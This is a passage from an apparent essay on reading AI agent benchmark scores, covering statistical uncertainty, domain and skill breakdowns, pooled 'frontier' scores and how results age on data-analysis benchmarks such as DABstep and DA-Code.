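independent ones. Here *m* averages 16.4. If *r* were 0.5, the hard tasks would be worth only about 43 independent tasks. The standard error of the best launch score, 14.55%, would then be 5.4 points instead of 1.8. That score belonged to o4-mini, which solved 55 hard tasks, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini each solved 52. A lead of three variants could come from a single core question.

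Close rankings on larger benchmarks have the same problem. Dong and colleagues found that the top ten agents on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark with 500 tasks, were within 3.6 points of one another and formed a single tier. The order of agents within a tier mostly reflects chance, and a leaderboard could show this by printing tiers instead of ranks.

### Profiles behind a total

Reporting separate scores for each domain or skill can help a buyer, but each score is then based on fewer tasks than the total. Sun and colleagues ran 12 combinations of scaffold and model on AgenticDataBench, which has 344 tasks from 15 domains. Total scores ranged from 31.6 to 48.8. Codex with Kimi-K2.5 had the highest total, but it scored 74.0 on loan-risk tasks and 23.3 on real-estate tasks, so its total poorly predicts its score in either domain.

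Two models in the scaffold smolagents had almost the same total:

| Model in smolagents | Total | Entertainment | Marketing | Social networks | Cost per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5 | 47.1 | 69.3 | 37.3 | 59.7 | $0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46.7 | 51.1 | 47.5 | 67.0 | $1.66 |

Someone who analyses marketing data might choose Claude Sonnet 4.6 on this evidence, although the domain scores are imprecise. A domain has only about 23 tasks on average, which gives a standard error of roughly 10 points for a pass/fail score near 50%. Even the 18-point gap in entertainment could be partly chance, especially since the table shows the domains where the two models differ most. The cost difference, a factor of more than 20, is much more certain, but the total score doesn't include it.

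Sun and colleagues also break the results down by skill, such as handling missing data or merging tables. Experts labelled each task with the skills it requires, 23.5 on average from a list of 433. A language model then compared the agent's solution with the reference and scored each skill. Agents did worst at aligning and merging data, making histograms and cleaning text.

Skill scores could be more useful than a total to someone deciding which steps to check, but they are weaker evidence than the task scores. A typical skill appears only about 19 times in the benchmark, and some published scores may be based on as few as three uses. The language model is also given the task score and has to give skill scores in line with it. This produces much of the broad agreement between skill scores and task scores that Sun and colleagues see as support for the method.

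The cause of a low skill score can also be hard to identify. With all three language models, DA-Agent did badly at training and running predictive models. Sun and colleagues blame its limit of one minute per step, which would mean the low scores came from the scaffold's settings rather than a lack of skill. But scores didn't improve significantly when the researchers raised the limit on up to ten tasks that had failed because of it, so this explanation is uncertain.

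Combining the best results of several agents produces another misleading total. In *Messier*, Krsteski and colleagues report a "frontier" score of 0.57 for professional and office tasks, a group that includes DABstep. They take the highest success rate any agent achieved on each task, then average over tasks and benchmarks. If one agent solved only the first half of a benchmark and another solved only the second half, this method would give a score of 1. Krsteski and colleagues warn that no single agent necessarily performs at the frontier level.

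### How scores age

A score can represent its tasks fairly but come from agents that nobody would choose today. *Fail Loudly* reports September 2026 results for DA-Code's original scaffold, DA-Agent, with the newer model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so readers can estimate the change since 2024.

| DA-Code category | GPT-4 in DA-Agent (2024) | DeepSeek-V4-Flash in DA-Agent (2026) | DeepSeek-V4-Flash in RADAR (2026) |
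| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data wrangling | 30.4 | 33.9 | 42.4 |
| Machine learning | 48.4 | 51.5 | 62.6 |
| Exploratory analysis | 24.6 | 44.3 | 53.2 |
| Total | 30.5 | 43.6 | 52.9 |

With nearly the same scaffold, the total rose by 13.1 points, though some of the gain may have come from allowing 25 rounds of decisions in the newer runs instead of 20 steps. Exploratory analysis improved by 19.7 points, but wrangling and machine learning improved by only about three each. Because exploratory analysis makes up three fifths of the benchmark, it accounts for 11.8 of the 13.1 points. The rise in the total is therefore good evidence of progress in exploratory analysis but weak evidence of progress in the other two categories. RADAR's higher scores suggest that DA-Agent was limiting the newer model's performance in all three categories.

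DABstep's best-known launch result covers only the hard tasks, so comparing it with later scores requires some care. In June 2025, Egg and colleagues reported that o4-mini scored 14.55% on these tasks in a simple scaffold that let it reason and run Python. In September 2026, RADAR with DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached 47.1% on the hard tasks and 52.4% overall. Comparing 14.55% with 52.4% would exaggerate the gain, because o4-mini also solved 76.39% of the easy tasks, which brought its overall score to 24.4%. The newer model alone doesn't explain the rise, since DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored between 0.5% and 22.8% on the hard tasks in six other scaffolds.

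These newer scores aren't upper limits on what agents can do. DeepSeek-V4-Flash is a cheap model, and RADAR's run on all 104 KramaBench tasks cost $1.16 in total. Memorization may also have inflated some of the gains, because DA-Code has been public since 2024 and many of its tasks come from published code. Partly to address this concern, *Fail Loudly* reran KramaBench with the older GPT-4.1 mini. RADAR's score fell to 0.460, but it still beat the other scaffolds. Its lead is therefore unlikely to depend on a recent model having seen the tasks, but the test can't show how much of the newer model's higher score comes from memorization.

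Old scores are also cited as if they described current agents. In *From FAIR to AWARE* (November 2026), Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues argue that Earth-science data need machine-readable instructions and warnings before agents can use them safely. They support their claim that agents "remain unreliable" with scores of 34.1% on DSBench and 32.4% on ScienceAgentBench, and write that the broader benchmarks "establish capability limits". Both scores date from 2024, so they show what the best agents tested then achieved under particular conditions, not a limit on later agents.

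ScienceAgentBench's 32.4% is clearly out of date. Moussa and colleagues reported 44.1% for Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the original tasks, and newer models have appeared since. DSBench's 34.1% is for its spreadsheet questions, so Stoisser and colleagues' more recent results on some of its prediction tasks can't replace it. Without a newer result on the same questions, we don't know whether the current score is still about a third.

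The case for better-labelled data doesn't depend on these two numbers. Kuznetsov and colleagues also describe an agent that produced a convincing figure of river-basin water balance but left out a necessary weighting for land area. In another of their examples, agents on the benchmark TerraBench chose tools fairly well, but more than 84% of their numerical results fell outside the permitted tolerance. These examples directly concern how agents handle Earth-science data, though they too apply only to the agents the researchers tested.
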